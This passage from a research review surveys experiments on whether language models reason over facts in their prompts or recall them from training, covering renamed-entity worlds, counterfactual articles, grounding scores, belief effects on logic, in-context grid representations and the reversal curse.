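| One-step retrieval | 49.8 / 24.4 (25.4) | 37.3 / 17.2 (20.1) | 43.5 / 22.1 (21.5) | 41.0 / 20.2 (20.8) |
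| Interleaved retrieval | 54.3 / 38.1 (16.2) | 46.8 / 38.3 (8.5) | 38.3 / 23.6 (14.7) | 30.7 / 18.4 (12.3) |
| All needed pages supplied | 88.1 / 90.1 (−2.0) | 75.4 / 80.3 (−4.9) | 73.6 / 82.8 (−9.2) | 66.4 / 76.7 (−10.3) |

Without any pages, the models scored almost nothing in the renamed world and about 20 points higher in the real one. The low scores confirm that the models could not guess the renamed answers from the questions alone. With all the needed pages in the prompt, the models did slightly better in the renamed world than in the real one. Gu and colleagues think that what a model remembers about real entities can interfere with its use of what it reads, a problem that needs separate tests.

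These models can therefore chain two to four facts about things they have never encountered, at least when the prompt contains all the facts. GPT-5-mini is unlikely to have scored 90.1 by reciting from memory. Scores fell sharply only when the models relied on a search for the facts.

### Finding the evidence

One-step retrieval raised scores in both worlds but widened the gap between them by 4.0 points for GPT-5-mini and by 1.3 for Gemini-2.0-Flash. A question about Derek Veylan's birthplace contains nothing that points to the page on Metronis, so a single search will often miss that page. For GPT-5-mini, the first five results contained about 45% of the needed pages in the renamed world and 56% in the real one. The search program used a language model to index the pages, so it may also have benefited from familiar names.

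That 11-point difference seems too small to explain a 25-point gap in the answers. The rest probably comes from the model filling in missing facts. Given only the page on Ryan Reynolds, a model can find that he was born in Vancouver and supply from its training whom Vancouver is named after. Given only the page on Derek Veylan, it can find that he was born in Metronis, but its training included no facts about Metronis.

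Interleaved retrieval addresses this because once the model has written that Veylan was born in Metronis, the next search can look for Metronis. Compared with the closed-book condition, it narrowed the gap by 5.2 points for GPT-5-mini and 10.3 for Gemini-2.0-Flash. In the renamed world, the share of needed pages found rose to 52% for GPT-5-mini and 58% for Gemini.

For short chains, then, finding the evidence was a bigger obstacle than combining it. But the two are hard to separate completely. In a multi-hop question, the model has to work out from one fact which fact to look for next, so a poor search can be a failure of reasoning.

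The gap also narrowed for both gpt-oss models, but they had trouble following the format of the interleaved prompt, and their real-world scores fell below those they had achieved with one-step retrieval. As in the rotated worlds, the small gap means little because both scores were low.

Memory may not explain all of the gap. Real names often describe what they name. The writer Robert Silverberg won the Locus Award for Best Fantasy Novel, while his renamed counterpart won The Literary Lantern, which gives a reader or a search program much less information. Moving the dates also gives that counterpart an award in 2043, which may be unusual input for a model.

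A gap near zero can mislead too. Markowitz and colleagues also renamed the countries in their graphs and found an overall difference of only 0.2 points. They point out that memory was little help in their test. If a graph contains only some of France's borders, a memorized count of the countries France borders doesn't help a model count the borders in the graph. The gap measures reliance on memory only when the remembered answer would be correct.

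### Following links through an unfamiliar world

In the navigation task, a model starts on one page and has to reach another within 30 steps by clicking links. The shortest route typically takes 5 clicks and never more than 11. Gu and colleagues ran all six of their models on this task, including two versions of Kimi-K2, first showing them only the links and then adding the text of each page.

With links only, GPT-5-mini reached the target 50.8% of the time in the real world and 19.8% in the renamed one. Adding page text raised these figures to 52.3% and 30.6%, a far larger gain in the renamed world. Across the six models, the gap between the two worlds ranged from 15.4 to 31.0 points with links only and from 9.1 to 21.7 points with page text.

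The models' written reasoning suggests that this is because they could use prior knowledge as a shortcut in the real world but not in the renamed one. In the real world with links only, GPT-5-mini mentioned something it had not yet seen on any page in 48% of its steps, and Gemini-2.0-Flash did so in 60%. For example, one model trying to reach the page for the Brussels metropolitan area chose Ghent, and its reasoning was that Ghent is in Belgium.

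A person who knows Belgium would also reach Brussels faster than someone exploring an invented country, so a gap in this task is weaker evidence of poor reasoning than a gap in question answering would be. Gu and colleagues had no condition that gave the models the whole network of links, so their results can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from bad planning and how much from missing background knowledge.

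### Longer chains in invented worlds

SynthWorlds questions need at most four facts. *PhantomWiki* (Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer chains in a wholly invented world. Its program generates family trees and friendships, gives each character a job and a hobby, and writes a short article about each character from sentence templates. A grammar then nests relations to produce questions such as "Who is the nephew of the friend of David?"

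The program computes the answers with Prolog, a language for logical rules. Under one rule, Y is X's nephew if X has a sibling A and A has a son Y. The articles mention only immediate family, so "nephew" takes two steps of reasoning and "second cousin" takes five. Every run creates new characters, so the answers are very unlikely to have been in a model's training data.

With 50 characters, all the articles fit easily into the prompt. Models answered the easiest questions almost perfectly, but scores fell as the number of steps grew and were close to zero by about 15 steps. A question can have several answers, so F1 here compares lists of names. GPT-4o averaged an F1 of 50.7 when it reasoned step by step. The table shows how its score changed with the size of the world.

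| Characters | All articles in the prompt | One search before answering | Searching while reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50.7 | 20.5 | 38.7 |
| 500 | 41.0 | 13.6 | 37.4 |
| 5,000 | Too long to fit | 10.1 | 36.9 |

The two columns with searching agree with SynthWorlds. A single search can find David's article but not his friend's, while a model that searches as it reasons can use the first article to find the second. The first column qualifies the good results in SynthWorlds, because the models failed on long chains even when the prompt contained all the evidence. They may have lost some points for incomplete lists rather than faulty logic, and a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer may have cut off the models that reason at length.

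All the models in this test date from 2024 or early 2025. PhantomWiki also has no real-world counterpart, so a model could score low because the chain was too long or because it lacked background knowledge it would normally use. Gu and colleagues built their paired worlds partly to remove this ambiguity.

### Where a chain breaks

A wrong final answer does not show which step of the reasoning failed. Saparov and He's *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners* (2022) introduced PrOntoQA, a test in which a program can check every step. Each problem describes a small ontology, a hierarchy of categories with properties. *How to think step-by-step* (2024) gives a typical fictional example, in which tumpuses are bright, lempuses are tumpuses, and Max is a lempus. The model has to decide whether Max is bright.

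Saparov and He also made true ontologies, in which, for example, cats are carnivores, and false ones, in which, for example, all mammals are cats. The sentences are simple enough for their program to translate each line of a model's reasoning back into logic and test whether it followed from the lines before.

They tested models from the GPT-3 family, and only the most capable, an InstructGPT model, did better than chance. On five-step problems with invented categories, 93.2% of the model's proof steps were strictly valid. Its main weakness was planning. When several valid steps were available, it sometimes took one that led away from the answer, and then often failed to return to the correct proof. When the prompt listed the facts in the opposite order from the proof, its accuracy on five-step problems fell to chance.

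When the ontologies were true, the model did as well on five steps as on three, because it could skip steps whose conclusions it already knew. A test that used only real categories would therefore have overestimated how well it could plan. The valid steps are still useful evidence about what a model can learn from text. The model could correctly apply a rule to a category that doesn't exist, and it had no training on images, although it had received feedback from human raters.

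Models have become much better at planning since then. *GraphWalk* (Ghandi, Mahyar and Klaiman, 2026) tested models on ten mazes, each on a 10-by-10 grid with a route of at least 15 steps. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each solved one maze when the whole layout was in the prompt. The reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering, solved all ten.

Very small models do badly even on chains of family relations. Kelesis, Bougiatiotis and Paliouras (2026), in *Enhancing Small Language Models Reasoning through Knowledge Graph Grounding*, tested three models with 1 to 4 billion weights on stories that require 2 to 10 steps to work out how two people are related. With the correct triples in the prompt instead of the story, accuracy was between 8% and 19%. When the prompt contained the story and the correct answer, the models still scored only 34% to 63%. Part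 of the problem must therefore lie in following the task or the format, rather than in combining facts. More experiments could include this simple check of supplying the answer.

### New combinations of familiar relations

A model might answer a three-step question without reasoning through each step if it has learned that combination of relations as a unit. Wold, Simon and colleagues tested for this in *Compositional Generalization with Grounded Language Models* (2024), using computer-generated graphs of invented universities. A typical question is whether a professor teaches a course that has a student supervised by another professor. The answer is yes if the graph connects the two professors through that chain of relations.

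Each form of question had equal numbers of yes and no cases, so a model couldn't infer the answer from the wording alone. In the no cases, a different chain of the same length connected the two people, so a model couldn't succeed just by noticing that they were linked.

Wold and colleagues combined BERT, a small language model from 2018, with a separate network that processes graphs. They trained four versions of this system on 10,000 questions for each of the first two kinds of test. The third kind used new combinations of relations that had all appeared in training. Guessing would score 50%.

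| Test | Steps in training | Steps in testing | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same length | 2 | 2 | 92–98% |
| Same length | 3 | 3 | 71–85% |
| Same length | 4 | 4 | 62–69% |
| Longer chains | 2 and 3 | 4 | 59–62% |
| Length in between | 2 and 4 | 3 | 64–67% |
| Shorter chains | 3 and 4 | 2 | 60–64% |
| New combinations | 2 | 2 | 54–64% |
| New combinations | 3 | 3 | 57–76% |
| New combinations | 4 | 4 | 62–65% |

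The most informative failure is on shorter chains. A system that follows one relation at a time should find two steps easier than three or four, but systems trained on longer questions scored at most 64% on two-step ones. Systems trained on two-step questions scored over 90%. Wold and colleagues conclude that the systems memorised whole combinations of relations.

This result does not transfer directly to a large language model reading a graph in its prompt. BERT is tiny by current standards, the graph never appeared as text, and the systems had to learn the task from a limited number of examples. The method also transfers less easily, because nobody can be sure which combinations of common relations were in a large model's training text. An experimenter can leave a combination such as "the employer of the author's sister" out of the examples in the prompt, but it may still be in the training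 text. Inventing relations and defining them in the prompt would give the experimenter firmer control.

### From writing queries to exploring the graph

Full knowledge bases are far too large for a prompt. Freebase, which many older tests use, contains 45 million entities and 3 billion facts. Researchers therefore tried having the model translate a question into a formal query, which the database then runs. In KB-BINDER, Li, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot In-context Learning for Knowledge Base Question Answering*, did this without training the model on the task. They showed Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, up to 100 questions with their queries and then gave it a new question. For a question about which file format has data compression as its genre, the query is:

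```
(AND computer.file_format
     (JOIN computer.file_format.genre Data Compression))
```

JOIN finds everything whose genre is data compression, and AND keeps only the file formats. Codex had no access to the database, so its first draft often used relation names that didn't exist in it. A second program replaced each of these with the closest real name and ran the resulting queries.

On three-step questions about films, KB-BINDER got 99.5% right with five examples per prompt, slightly better than the best system trained on the full set of more than 100,000 questions. On GrailQA, a broader test based on Freebase, its F1 was 58.5, against 78.7 for the best trained system. The version with these scores used examples chosen from the training questions most similar to the new one. On another test, WebQSP, choosing examples this way raised F1 from 53.2 to 74.4, so the method still benefited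 from a large labelled collection.

KB-BINDER was an important step for searching databases, but we can learn little from its scores about whether Codex could reason over the facts, because the database chained them together. Codex only had to recognise the structure of the question, and the real names in these tests may have helped it do so.

Translating a question into a query in one go is also fragile, because a model that writes a bad query may have no useful way to recover. Ghandi and colleagues instead let a model explore a graph with a few basic tools, such as finding a node or listing its neighbours. The model chooses each step after seeing the result of the last one, so it does the chaining itself. This worked better than putting the entire graph into the prompt for every model family they tested, and the advantage grew with the size of the graph.

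Ghandi and colleagues' graphs had only 100 to 500 nodes, and the comparison without tools gave the model every fact it needed. Models did well in SynthWorlds once they had the right pages, but they read ten pages and answered questions about a handful of facts. Some of Ghandi and colleagues' questions involve counting or listing every matching path in a graph. Having all the evidence helps much less when most of it is irrelevant or when the answer depends on nearly all of it.

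### What renaming leaves in place

Gu and colleagues rename entities such as Vancouver but deliberately keep concepts such as "city", "born" and "named after". They distinguish facts about particular entities, which renaming makes useless, from general knowledge, for example that hospitals have doctors or that a parent's parent is a grandparent. A model needs general knowledge to recognise that a question about a "namesake" concerns the relation "named after".

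A high score in a renamed world therefore shows that a model can reason over new facts using concepts it already had, but not how it acquired those concepts. Some of the models in SynthWorlds had trained on images as well as text, and all of them had further training after they learned to predict text. Even for a model trained only on text, Harnad could say that the concept of a parent came from the people who wrote that text.

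An experimenter can also remove familiar concepts. PrOntoQA invents its categories, and Ghandi and colleagues gave random labels to everything in their larger graphs, including the relations. This leaves a model almost nothing to recall from training, but it also makes the task much less about the world.

Renaming the relations also makes some inferences impossible. In the family of Edith, Mara, Jon and Paul, finding Jon's mother-in-law depends on knowing that marriage holds in both directions. If "married to" becomes "r17", neither a model nor a person can know this unless the prompt states it. Comparing a model's scores when only the people are renamed with its scores when the relations are renamed too would therefore show how much its reasoning depends on what it has learned about marriage.

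## Checking that an answer comes from the prompt and not from memory

If a prompt includes an article about the Eiffel Tower and a model correctly answers that the tower is in Paris, the model may have used the article or recalled the fact from training. Its answer would be the same either way. Inventing all the names, as in SynthWorlds, prevents the model from relying on memory, but people mostly ask about real things, and a model's memory of those may be wrong or out of date. Gu and colleagues' models did slightly worse with real names than with invented ones, even when given every page they needed. An experimenter can find out which source a model relies on by writing a prompt that contradicts what the model learned in training.

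For example, a prompt might describe the phone software iOS 8 as a Nintendo product and then ask who developed it. The answer "Nintendo" is false, but it has contextual grounding because it is based on the prompt. The true answer, "Apple", isn't based on the prompt. We can't tell from either answer whether the model's word "Nintendo" refers to the company, which is a question of referential grounding. A model can have contextual grounding even when there is nothing to refer to, as with the invented cities in SynthWorlds.

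### Articles that contradict what the model knows

The iOS 8 example comes from Fakepedia, a collection of false articles that Monea, Peyrard and colleagues built for this purpose in *A Glitch in the Matrix?* (2023). They started with 27,610 facts from Wikipedia, stored as subject-relation-object triples, and kept the 5,327 for which GPT2-XL, a text-only model, gave the true object the highest probability. For each fact, they then picked the four false objects of the same kind, such as other companies, to which GPT2-XL gave the lowest probability. GPT-3.5 wrote a paragraph presenting each false fact as true. Filters removed the paragraphs that failed to do so, which left 6,090, and human checkers approved 97% of a sample of 100.

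In a two-step version, the paragraph describes the software of Nintendo's Wii U console as a Yahoo product and adds that the iPod Nano has the same manufacturer as that software. The model has to combine these claims to answer that Yahoo makes the iPod Nano.

Each question offered the true object and the false one, so guessing would pick each 50% of the time. Without a paragraph, every model chose the true object at least 91.9% of the time, so the models knew the facts. The table shows how often they chose the paragraph's answer instead, with and without an instruction to rely only on the paragraph.

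| Model | One step, instructed | One step, not instructed | Two steps, instructed | Two steps, not instructed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 90% | 60% | 49% |
| Llama2-7B | 22% | 1% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama2-13B | 84% | 70% | 82% | 58% |
| Llama2-70B | 90% | 73% | 71% | 50% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (November 2023) | 50% | 27% | 10% | 2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 28% | 1% | 50% | 5% |

GPT-4 Turbo's 1% is not clearly a failure. A person who reads that Nintendo developed iOS 8 may well still answer "Apple" when asked who developed it, because the question is about iOS 8 and not about the paragraph. The 28% is more clearly a failure, because the prompt told the model to use only the paragraph. Some paragraphs may also have cued the true answer. The one about iOS 8, for example, mentions iPhones and a partnership between Nintendo and Apple.

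The format mattered too. When Llama2-7B completed a sentence instead of choosing between two options, it gave the paragraph's answer 58.9% of the time.

All these models date from 2023. Wu and Xiao found that the best models now almost always follow a prompt that redefines a familiar word. But a redefinition is easier to accept than a false article, because a user can give a word any meaning within a conversation, while a model may be right to reject an article about Nintendo.

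### Tracing an answer through the model

Monea and colleagues also looked inside the model for the source of an answer. A language model passes each token's vector through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and then a small network called an MLP transforms each token's vector separately. Earlier research had found that MLPs store many of the facts a model can recall.

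The method, a form of causal tracing, runs the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model answers normally. The experimenter records all its internal states and the probability of its answer, P(clean).
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter replaces the subject of the question, such as "iOS 8", with a meaningless marker. The probability of the same answer usually falls, to P(corrupted).
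3. In the restored run, the subject is still missing, but the experimenter puts some of the states from the clean run back in place. The probability partly recovers, to P(restored).

The effect of those states is the share of the lost probability that they bring back:

effect = (P(restored) − P(corrupted)) / (P(clean) − P(corrupted))

If the probability falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and restoring some states raises it to 0.5, those states have an effect of 50%. Monea and colleagues restored one token at a time, across all layers, in GPT2-XL and Llama2-7B. When the models answered from memory, the MLPs at the subject's last token had a large effect. When the models followed the paragraph, no single component had a much larger effect than the others.

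Monea and colleagues trained a classifier to detect the difference using 18 of these measurements. The data came from GPT2-XL's answers, half of them grounded in the paragraph and half not. The classifier correctly identified the type for 92.8% of answers it had not seen. A classifier given only the probabilities from the clean and corrupted runs, without the internal measurements, was correct 76.3% of the time.

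The classifier is unnecessary on Fakepedia, however, because the answer itself shows whether it came from the prompt or from memory. The classifier would be useful when the two agree, as with the Eiffel Tower. Monea and colleagues did not test it on such cases, and doing so would be hard because the experimenter would have no independent way to know which source the model had used.

### Using every needed fact and nothing else

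A longer response can contain the right answer and still add information that isn't in the prompt. *How Well Do Large Language Models Truly Ground?* (Lee, Joo and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a company that asks a model about job candidates and supplies their résumés. Omitting a candidate's qualification would be unfair to that candidate, and adding one from the model's memory would be unfair to the others. The paper therefore counts a response as grounded only if it uses all the necessary facts in the supplied text and adds none from elsewhere.

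To measure this, they split texts into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each carry one piece of information. "Napoleon is a French general" becomes "Napoleon is French" and "Napoleon is a general". Precision is the share of the response's facts that appear in the supplied text, recall is the share of the necessary facts that appear in the response, and F1 combines them as in SynthWorlds. Suppose a question requires four facts from a résumé, and a model gives three of them, plus one unnecessary fact from the résumé and one from memory. Its precision is 4/5, recall is 3/4, and F1 is 0.77.

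Lee and colleagues tested 25 models on 480 questions about Wikipedia passages. GPT-3.5-instruct scored highest on the unaltered passages, at 65.7. Changing key facts to contradict what models had learned lowered scores by 4.7 points on average. Adding related but unnecessary passages lowered them more, by 10.7 points.

The usual test checks only whether the response contains the right answer, and it showed little difference between Llama2-13B (81.56%) and its chat version (84.79%). Their grounding scores differed much more, at 26.09 and 55.91, because the plain version tended to write at length and include material from memory.

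The stricter score still can't identify the source of every fact. If a fact is in both the passage and the model's memory, the response gets credit for it whichever source the model used. Changing the passages solves this only for the facts that were changed. Recall was also lower than precision for all the models, possibly in part because a short, correct answer leaves out supporting facts.

Models can also go beyond the prompt by inventing missing information. In *Pause or Fabricate?*, Qiu, Wu and colleagues (2026) removed a necessary number from school mathematics problems. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, recognised that something was missing in 28.0% of them. When the prompt warned that information might be missing, this rose to 81.5%, so the model could often spot the gap but didn't usually check for one. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for stopping to ask raised the figure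 to 88.0%. The training also raised the share of problems the model solved after receiving the number, from 20.6% to 73.5%.

### Believing the conclusion

A logic problem supplies the premises, and a reasoner should judge whether the conclusion follows from them, regardless of whether they already believe it. People find this difficult. Many people who are told that all students read, and that some readers write essays, accept that some students must write essays. Far fewer accept the argument when "write essays" is replaced with "are professors", although both arguments have the same invalid form. In an experiment by Evans and colleagues, people accepted invalid arguments with believable conclusions 90% of the time.

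Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave people and models the same new problems. On the easiest, which began with premises such as "If puddles are bigger than seas", both did well, and belief made no detectable difference to accuracy. On arguments like the one about students, people and all the models were more accurate when the believable answer was also the logical one.

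The hardest problems used the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Testing the rule requires turning over D and 7, but people often choose 3 instead of 7. They do much better when the cards show drinks and ages and the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21. Familiar content also helped the models, though they generally did better than people overall. Lampinen and colleagues cite a study in which even academic mathematicians got the abstract version right less than half the time. Mathematicians can reason, so a belief effect is poor evidence that a model can't reason at all.

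Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, measured the effect in newer models. They wrote 1,280 arguments about related categories, such as labradors, dogs and canines, and asked whether each was valid. Qwen2.5-32B had these accuracies on the arguments reserved for testing:

| Argument | Conclusion | Answering directly | Reasoning step by step |
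|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | True | 100.0% | 98.7% |
| Valid | False | 60.9% | 93.1% |
| Invalid | False | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| Invalid | True | 67.5% | 86.6% |

Their measure of the content effect averages the advantage that a helpful belief gives on valid and invalid arguments. For direct answers, this is [(100.0 − 60.9) + (98.0 − 67.5)] / 2 = 34.8 points, or 0.348. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it to 0.096. For Qwen3-14B, which was trained in long reasoning, it fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

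Bertolazzi and colleagues also found a likely cause inside the models. They took a model's average activations when it judged arguments valid and subtracted its average activations when it judged them invalid, which gave a direction in the model's internal space. They found a second direction the same way for true and false statements. The cosine similarity between the two was 0.53 to 0.64, while the validity direction had little similarity to the directions for two unrelated yes-or-no judgements. Adding the truth direction to the activations also changed the model's judgements of validity. The models seem to represent truth and validity in partly the same way, so one judgement can affect the other.

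Researchers now penalise this leak directly. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a competition with 960 arguments, balanced so that belief helps as often as it hurts. The score is

accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

A system gets full credit for its accuracy only if its content effect is zero.

### Words on an arbitrary grid

All these tests supply facts in sentences, but a prompt can also convey structure without describing it. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. They generated a long walk on the grid, moving to a neighbouring word at each step, and gave Llama-3.1-8B only the resulting list of words. The model had to predict a word that could come next. Because the placement was random, the model could not have learned in training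 that, for example, "apple" was next to "bird".

Park and colleagues averaged the activations for each word over the most recent 50 tokens and plotted the averages in two dimensions. After enough steps the plot looked like the grid. They measured this with Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ Aᵢⱼ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

Here hᵢ is the average activation for word i, and Aᵢⱼ is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. Suppose apple, car, bird and water stand in a line and each activation is a single number. With the values 1, 2, 3 and 4, the energy is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, counting each pair once. With 1, 4, 2 and 3, it is 9 + 4 + 1 = 14. The energy would also be zero if every word had the same activation. To rule this out, Park and colleagues repeated the analysis with standardised activations and got similar but noisier results.

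Accuracy, measured as the total probability the model gives to valid next words, rose slowly as the walk grew longer, then suddenly much faster shortly after the energy reached its lowest point. On the 4-by-4 grid, accuracy reached about 0.90 after roughly 1,000 words, and larger grids needed longer walks.

The model's activations also retained prior knowledge. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two main dimensions of the activations still showed the days in their usual order, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. With enough examples, the model predicted the new order anyway.

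### Is the grid doing any work?

Park and colleagues suggested that the model works out the layout and then uses it to predict. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposes a simpler explanation based on the induction circuit, a well-known copying mechanism in language models. If "bird" followed "apple" earlier in the text, the circuit predicts "bird" the next time "apple" appears. Every step in the walk joins two neighbours, so the model can always give a valid answer by copying an earlier step, without working out the layout.

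The circuit has two kinds of attention head, the units that move information between tokens. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's activations, and induction heads use this to find the word that followed the current word when it last appeared. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to 0.30. With 32 other heads, chosen at random, switched off instead, accuracy was about 0.85.

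Previous-token heads could also produce the grid in the plot. They mix each word with whichever neighbour came before it, so over a long walk the word's average activation includes some information from all its neighbours. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors and added to each the average of its neighbours' vectors, and the grid appeared after a single round. Arditi acknowledges that this doesn't explain why the grid appears so late in the real model, since the previous-token heads are active from the start.

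There is some evidence that the layout affects predictions. When Park and colleagues shifted a word's activations to another word's position along the two main dimensions, the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new position 57% of the time on the grid, compared with 17% without the shift.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that copying and a representation of the layout work together. They alternated stretches of a walk on a grid with stretches of a walk on a ring, and found the two layouts in separate dimensions of the activations. They also transplanted activations from a grid prompt into a ring prompt. This made the model more likely to predict grid neighbours, even when the ring prompt had never shown the two words together. But the grid prompt had probably shown them together, so the transplanted activations may have carried over word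 pairs that the model had already copied. Their energy measure also doesn't fit their account well, because on the ring it rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the context grew, and a clearer layout should have lowered it.

### Whether models can use the map

Copying is enough to continue a walk, but not to work out which word lies two rows below another. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested this with four open models of 4 to 27 billion weights. They first confirmed that the layouts formed. On the 4-by-4 grid, the layout was clearest after 100 to 850 words, depending on the model and the prompt format.

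The models continued a walk well when the prompt ended partway through it. They did much worse when the walk was in the user's message and they had to reply with the next word, although the layout was just as clear in their activations. The two cases differ only by a short stretch of instructions and formatting. A copying mechanism could well fail in the second case, because the last word of the walk is no longer at the end of the prompt.

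In a harder task, the model read the walk, then pairs of words that illustrated a rule, such as "move two rows down", and had to apply the rule to a new word. The best scores, on the 4-by-4 grid, were about 40%. For a rule of one row down, picking any neighbour at random would score 33%. When Lepori and colleagues put every word's coordinates in the prompt, some models scored above 75%, so the rule was not the main obstacle. They call the representations formed during the walk largely inert, meaning that the model forms them but mostly does not use them to answer.

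The reasoning models GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had some success when the words lay along a line, but their accuracy fell sharply on grids. Gemini's scores were near perfect when the coordinates were written out. Both models are more than a year old, and their successors may do better. Still, the gap between being given a map and having to infer one is much larger than the gaps in SynthWorlds might suggest, because the SynthWorlds pages state every fact outright.

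Models can make better use of structure they already have. In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) stopped a model after each sentence of a story and asked it to rate the story for happiness, fear and four other emotions. The distances between emotions in its ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with those in its activations, and adding a direction for happiness to the activations changed the ratings. But six emotions give only 15 distances to compare, and the model had learned how emotions relate to one another before it read the stories.

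## Testing reasoning over facts learned in training

Gu and colleagues' models could chain up to four facts about invented people and places when every page they needed was in the prompt. Most of the information in a model's answers comes from its weights instead, and the model may not be able to combine stored facts as freely. This is hard to test because nobody knows exactly which facts a large model's training text contained, or in what wording. Experimenters therefore fine-tune a trained model, which means continuing its training on a small set of documents they have prepared, often about invented people or things. The test prompt then contains only a question, so a correct answer has to draw on the weights.

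### Facts that work in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities. Thirty facts gave the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", and another 30 gave the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each fact appeared in 30 wordings that kept the same order.

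The question "Who is the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'?" follows the order of the training sentence, while "Who is Uriah Hawthorne?" reverses it. A person who had learned the sentence could answer both. The largest GPT-3 model had these scores:

| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |

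The 50.0% is lower partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly. When the original sentence was in the prompt, the same model reversed it every time, so it could make the inference from the prompt but not from a fact in its weights.

A model could score near zero and still have learned a weak association, so Berglund and colleagues compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training documents. They found no significant difference in any of 12 training runs, and in 11 of them the correct name was on average slightly less probable. Larger models, more documents and a question-and-answer format didn't help, and neither did adding other celebrities whose facts appeared in both orders.

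They suggest a possible reason. Training on "A is B" adjusts the weights to make B more probable after A. This may add information about B to the model's representation of A, but that step doesn't train the model to predict A from B.

GPT-4 showed a similar pattern with real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. Given the parent, it named the child 33% of the time, even with ten attempts at each question. The second figure covers only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the two percentages understate the gap. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment, because nobody knows how often each order appeared in GPT-4's training text.

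A sentence in the training text therefore differs from a triple in a knowledge base, which a query can look up by either its subject or its object. The difference is hard to see with widely repeated facts because people write them in both orders. But many facts are rare, and Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the problem would remain even if a model trained on the entire internet.

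Their remedy is to train on each text both forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. The sentence about Daphne Barrington would also appear as "'A Journey Through Time' of director the is Daphne Barrington", which gives the model practice predicting her name from the film. With the same amount of computation, models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than standard ones.

The training objective also affects whether a model can reverse facts it has learned. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which predicts the next token, with GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task and Llama 0%. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 points. Both approaches still train the model only on text, so the reversal curse comes from left-to-right prediction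 rather than from learning through text alone.

### The same facts in the prompt and in the weights

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, directly compared the two ways of learning. They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of documents or put the documents in its prompt, then asked the same questions. For the largest collections, the prompt held only an eighth of the documents, because longer prompts made the model's answers worse.

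One dataset used Berglund and colleagues' celebrities. Another had 100 comparisons between nonsense creatures, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and the model had to choose whether glon are more or less dangerous than femp. A third contained syllogisms. Given "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", the model had to pick "All troff are yomp" from six possible statements. The richest dataset disguised a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects by replacing the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words. For some categories, the documents gave only the larger category they belonged to, and the model had to infer the other facts about them.

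| Test | Fine-tuned on the documents | Documents in the prompt | Fine-tuned on documents plus inferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed celebrity facts | Near zero | Nearly perfect | About as good as the prompt |
| Reversed nonsense comparisons | Weakest | Somewhat better | Best |
| Syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Best |
| Categories with one known fact | Poor | Barely better | Still difficult |

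Each celebrity question offered four names, so the near-zero score was far below the 25% expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model always chose names that had come at the end of its training sentences, whatever the question. This bias could also explain why, in Berglund and colleagues' runs, the correct name was usually slightly less probable than a random one. A tester who sees a score of zero should therefore check whether the model is favouring answers it was trained to produce.

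For the last column, Lampinen and colleagues had a model write rephrasings and reversals of each training sentence. They also gave it the whole dataset in a prompt and asked for the consequences of one document at a time. Adding these inferences to the fine-tuning documents let the fine-tuned model recall conclusions it would otherwise have had to work out, without giving it new evidence about the invented world.

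The same thing can happen in ordinary pretraining, because people write down conclusions as well as premises. If a model answers a two-step question about famous people without any supporting text in the prompt, it may have combined two facts, or the conclusion may have appeared in its training data.

Fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals when the fact belonged to a larger structure. In the disguised hierarchy, a model that had learned the equivalent of "birds include eagles" could sometimes tell that eagles are a type of bird. Other training sentences, such as the equivalent of "eagles have wings", may have given the model another way to infer this. A test that uses only isolated facts may therefore underestimate what a model can do with connected ones.

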